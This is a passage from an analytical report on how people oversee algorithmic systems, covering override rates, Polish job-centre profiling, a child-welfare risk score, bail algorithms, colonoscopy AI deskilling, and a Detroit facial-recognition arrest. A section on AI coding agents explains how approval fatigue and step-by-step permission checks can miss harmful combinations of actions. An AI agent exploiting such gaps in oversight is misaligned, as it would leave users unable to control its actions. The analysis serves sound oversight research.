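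People who ask for a verdict may already be suspicious, or may want to feel less responsible for an accusation. An insurer that lets investigators decide when to consult a lie-detection algorithm might therefore see more accusations per consultation than one that displays a score on every file. Its investigators might also treat a matching verdict as independent confirmation of the suspicion that led them to consult the algorithm.

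Loconte and colleagues argue that information about accuracy and confidence can discourage people from blindly following an accusation. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant received that information. Participants also faced no penalty for a wrong judgement and didn't learn what would happen to a writer they accused. Comparing the same lie detector with and without confidence scores would be a better test.

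Limiting how far people can change the output may not fix underuse. In an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), which Loconte and colleagues also describe, an algorithm detected lies with 69% accuracy. Some participants could overrule it completely, while others could adjust its judgement only within set limits. Accuracy fell to about chance in both groups.

People deferred to a sensor about their own feelings but resisted an accurate algorithm about a stranger's honesty. This may be because the skin sensor measured something they could not observe, whereas the algorithm judged a text they had just read. If so, people may be most likely to defer to emotion software that uses signals they can't perceive, such as tiny changes in the voice. These signals are also the hardest for an overseer to check. Researchers would need to test this explanation by showing people the same label but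 attributing it to different kinds of evidence.

### Testing people who use emotion labels at work

None of these studies set out to test professional overseers on the output of an emotion recognition system they use at work. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw each group of faces for half a second, the lie detector was fictitious, and the Facebook users were reading their own messages. A call-centre supervisor has more context and practice, and may know that a particular customer always sounds abrupt. But experience with people does not guarantee better judgement. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are not significantly better than other people at detecting lies.

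A more relevant experiment would play recorded calls to supervisors, some with labels from a working system and some without. Immediately after each call, the caller would have reported how they felt, before seeing any label that could influence their answer. Researchers could compare each supervisor's decision with the caller's report and, separately, with the opinions of other listeners. Together, the comparisons would show whether supervisors were detecting the software's mistakes about how callers sounded, its mistakes about how they felt, or neither.

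## Records and case reports from systems in use

Records of systems in use show how overseers behave on the job, but usually don't show which of their decisions were right. The easiest figure to extract from these records is the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change.

### What an override rate leaves out

Two imaginary offices each receive 10,000 outputs a year and override 100 of them, a rate of 1%.

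| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 90 | 20 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 2,060 |

An office with a good system and careful staff can have the same override rate as one with a poor system and staff who might as well choose their overrides at random. An inspector who saw only the override rates could not tell the two offices apart.

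The override rate does set an upper limit on how many errors the staff can have caught:

largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ system's error rate

In the second office, this is 1% ÷ 20%, or 5%. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence of poor oversight if someone has separately established that the system is often wrong, but very weak evidence otherwise.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

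In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system in its almost 350 job centres. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles. Eight of these, including age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview at a computer. Clerks matched people's answers to fixed lists, such as the 22 possible answers to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work.

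The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Between 2% and 5% of people went into the first profile, for those likely to find work quickly. About two-thirds went into the second, which received the most resources. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction. In practice, job centres offered this group little.

Clerks had the final say, but early statistics indicated that they overrode the automated result in just under 1 in 100 cases. If, hypothetically, one profile in ten had been wrong, they would have corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrong ones.

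Trust in the system does not seem to explain this. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. A clerk who disagrees with a profile but accepts it to stay out of trouble does not have automation bias, so warnings about that bias would not help. A manager who defended reasonable overrides might help a lot.

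The government's case for the system probably made its results harder to override. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that policy-makers presented the tool's results as "objective" and frontline officials' assessments as "subjective". A clerk who changed a profile was therefore replacing a supposedly objective result with the kind of judgement the reform was meant to restrict. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. It found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how frontline staff oversaw the tool.

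The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. In some places they treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and they sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could also affect the score during the interview by choosing which of the 22 answers best matched what the person had said. The records would then show that the clerk had accepted the computer's result.

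Nobody recorded what the right profile would have been, so it is impossible to tell from the 1% figure how many people lost help they should have had. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the formal ground that parliament should have specified the data the system used. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

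### A fault in a child-welfare score

To separate good overrides from bad ones, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. In the evaluation that Green cites, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible for one kind of error.

Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by searching administrative records and giving each call a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is at least 18, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

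Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries had often returned zero when the true value was not zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the score that workers saw with the score the tool should have shown. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

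| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Of the last two groups, workers investigated the calls with an understated score about twice as often as the others. They would have investigated both groups equally often if they had simply followed the score on the screen. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw. The fault therefore led to few of the omission errors that might have been expected.

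Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They declined 43% of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all calls labelled mandatory. The difference is fairly small, though needing a supervisor's approval to decline these calls may have discouraged workers from doing so. For scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted overestimates.

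After the tool's launch, workers investigated about the same share of calls as before but chose different ones, so they were not ignoring it. The chance of investigation for calls that should have had the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers may have corrected individual outputs without noticing that the tool was malfunctioning. A worker who hears a caller describe a child in danger can order an investigation without suspecting that the score of 12 on the screen should have been 19. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that a neat summary might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment also found it difficult to detect a malfunction.

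Workers had good evidence besides the score, from the call itself and from the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. This is the problem of lost practice that Bainbridge described.

The study's main weakness is its definition of an error. A score counts as wrong if it differs from the one the tool should have calculated, but that score is only a prediction. A child with a correctly calculated score of 19 can still be safe. To find out whether workers made good decisions, researchers would need to know what happened to the children.

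The records only partly show whether workers chose the right calls to investigate. When the county investigates a call, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers decided that the family needed services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. This suggests that workers were right to investigate the calls whose scores were too low. There is no equivalent result for declined calls, because no social worker visited those families.

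Suppose workers investigate 60 of 100 calls and find that 30 of those 60 families need services. Of the 40 families they didn't investigate, anywhere from 0 to 40 could need services. Workers with this record could have found every family in need or missed more than half of them.

### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

The same problem affects bail decisions. Court records show whether a defendant released before trial missed a hearing or was arrested again, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated these missing outcomes and used them to score judges' overrides.

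One study covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

A judge may override a recommendation because they disagree with its prediction about the defendant or because they accept a different level of risk. Only the first reason concerns accuracy, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

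The judge would have detained some of the people in the algorithm's 80%, so those people's outcomes are missing. The researchers filled the gap using the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The following invented figures for defendants below a certain risk score show the idea.

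| Judge | Share released | Missed court or rearrested, among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 90% | 14% |
| C | 95% | 15% |
| Estimate for releasing everyone | 100% | 16% |

The rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share released, so extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. The method works best when some judges already release nearly everyone below the cutoff, because the line then needs little extension. Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation at many cutoffs to cover the judges' different release rates.

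An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, but this figure depends heavily on the method. If researchers assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant instead of using estimates, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

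The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used, so the difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

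A court could not easily use this evidence to limit overrides to the better judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who belongs in the 10%. The better judges had similar experience and political affiliations to the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The result may also not apply to every overseer. These judges usually decided before the hearing, based on the report, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. They had much less independent evidence than a hotline worker who has just spoken to a caller. The study also measures success by missed hearings and new arrests, the outcomes the law required these judges to consider. A new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime, and officials in other settings may have good reasons to override that are unrelated to prediction.

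The two studies use different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. The hotline workers corrected some scores that a fault had distorted, but nobody tested whether the workers predicted better than a working tool. The judges had a working tool, and most made its predictions worse. The same staff could produce both results, correcting some errors when the software fails but making its predictions slightly worse when it works.

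Override rates can also change without a change in accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed hearings and new arrests changed little. An auditor who watched only the override rate might have thought oversight was collapsing or that judges had learned to trust the tool.

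A possible reason is that a recommendation changes how much blame a decision-maker risks. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A judge who follows a recommendation to release somebody has an excuse if things go wrong, much as a Polish clerk who accepted the computer's profile had less to explain to a supervisor.

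### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

Bainbridge theorised that overseers lose skills they stop practising, but she had no measurements to support this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides supporting measurements from four Polish clinics.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Whether it was on depended on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced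 with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had spent an average of almost 28 years in the profession.

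Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in attention or effort as much as a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for growths. A doctor who has begun to wait for the software's markings could search less thoroughly when it is off but might recover quickly after a reminder, whereas a doctor who no longer recognises a flat, pale growth would need retraining.

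Other changes at the clinics could also explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors would lose skill in three months.

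The increase occurred because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers could not measure. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing or had lost skill.

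The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before its introduction (25.3% compared with 28.4%), although trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with it should have stayed the same or risen. A heavier workload, a different mix of patients, or a loss of skill that affected doctors even when they used the software would lower both rates. The drop could also be due to chance, so this comparison cannot establish the cause.

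The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that most of the growths no longer being found were less serious, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

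*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline in detection without AI at another centre, where half of the examination rooms had the software. It analysed colonoscopies in 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023. Doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them. The longer period makes this a better test of gradual skill loss, but the study was also observational, covered a single centre and left out examinations by novices, who may be the most affected.

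*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals, where doctors of all skill levels detected more adenomas with AI software. Patients benefit from that as long as the software works. Despite its size, the dataset measures only performance with AI, so it doesn't show how the same doctors would perform if the software broke down, or how well they find growths that the software fails to mark.

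Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill, since software that reliably spots growths would let them focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply, three of the original researchers describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and call for rigorous trials. The audits would be worthwhile whichever side is right, since a hospital that measures only assisted performance would not notice a decline in unassisted performance.

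### Approving an AI agent's actions

A doctor or judge reviews one output at a time, but an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing them and running commands. Agents that write software often ask the user's permission before a step that could cause damage. Approval fatigue occurs when these requests become so frequent that people approve them without reading them.

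The effort account of missed errors predicts this. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful (invented figures). At 30 seconds each, reading them all takes 100 minutes a day, and the user sees an average of one harmful request in a five-day week. If careful reading catches half of the harmful requests, each catch takes about 17 hours of reading, which few people would keep up.

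Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. It also found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

The 93% figure has the same weakness as any other agreement rate, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. A user may also refuse a safe step because it is not what they wanted.

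The figures on automatic approval and interruption suggest that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Automatic approval lets the agent act instead of only advising. A user who watches the overall direction and steps in when something looks odd may well catch more errors than one who clicks "yes" 200 times. But the number of interruptions does not measure errors caught, because a user can interrupt often and still miss the one command that deletes a customer database. Experienced users may also choose different tasks, so experience itself may not have caused the change.

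Step-by-step approval also works poorly against some dangers that arise from a combination of steps. Reading a customer file and uploading a file to a website may each be harmless, but together they can leak private data. A user who judges each request separately could reasonably approve both. The user would be more likely to notice the danger if they saw the whole plan or a summary of what the agent has done so far.

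On the other hand, a permission request is sometimes the last chance to prevent something irreversible, which is a reason to ask less often rather than never. If the agent in the example asked only about deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and did so five times a day, the user could read every request in under three minutes. Technical limits on which files and websites the agent can reach would have to contain the remaining risks. However, somebody must decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and users may assume that anything the agent does without asking is safe. They could then make an omission error by failing to notice a dangerous action that was left off the list.

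### From a face match to an arrest

Several people can handle a facial recognition result without any of them really checking it. In the Detroit case that Green discusses, police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had compared a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and returned his driving licence picture. The document sent to the detectives stated that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

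The detective therefore had to verify the match. This would have required evidence that did not depend on Williams's face, such as the location of his phone or something linking him to the stolen goods. Instead, police showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video.

The witness who formally confirmed the software's match did so by comparing the same poor image with a photograph that the software had selected because it resembled that image. The more closely a wrong match resembles the culprit, the more likely a witness is to make the same mistake as the software. The two reviewers whom the AI Act requires for a biometric match could share a mistake for the same reason.

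In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people solely because of a facial recognition result or a line-up that follows directly from one. This rule is better than a general instruction to be careful because it specifies what kind of evidence an officer must find, and a supervisor can check whether the file contains it.

The case shows that a wrongful arrest can happen this way and where someone could have prevented it, but not how common such arrests are. If ten wrongful arrests became public (a hypothetical figure), they would be 1% of 1,000 arrests that followed a match but 0.01% of 100,000. Ten would also be an undercount if other wrongly arrested people pleaded guilty or never learned that software had identified them.

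Reports of wrongful arrests also don't show how often detectives catch false matches. When a detective finds that a suspect was in another city and drops the lead, there is no arrest, no lawsuit and usually no news report. Bail records have a similar gap, since they don't show what detained people would have done if released. A police force could measure how often oversight worked and how often it failed if it logged every search, the checks officers made afterwards and what became of each lead.
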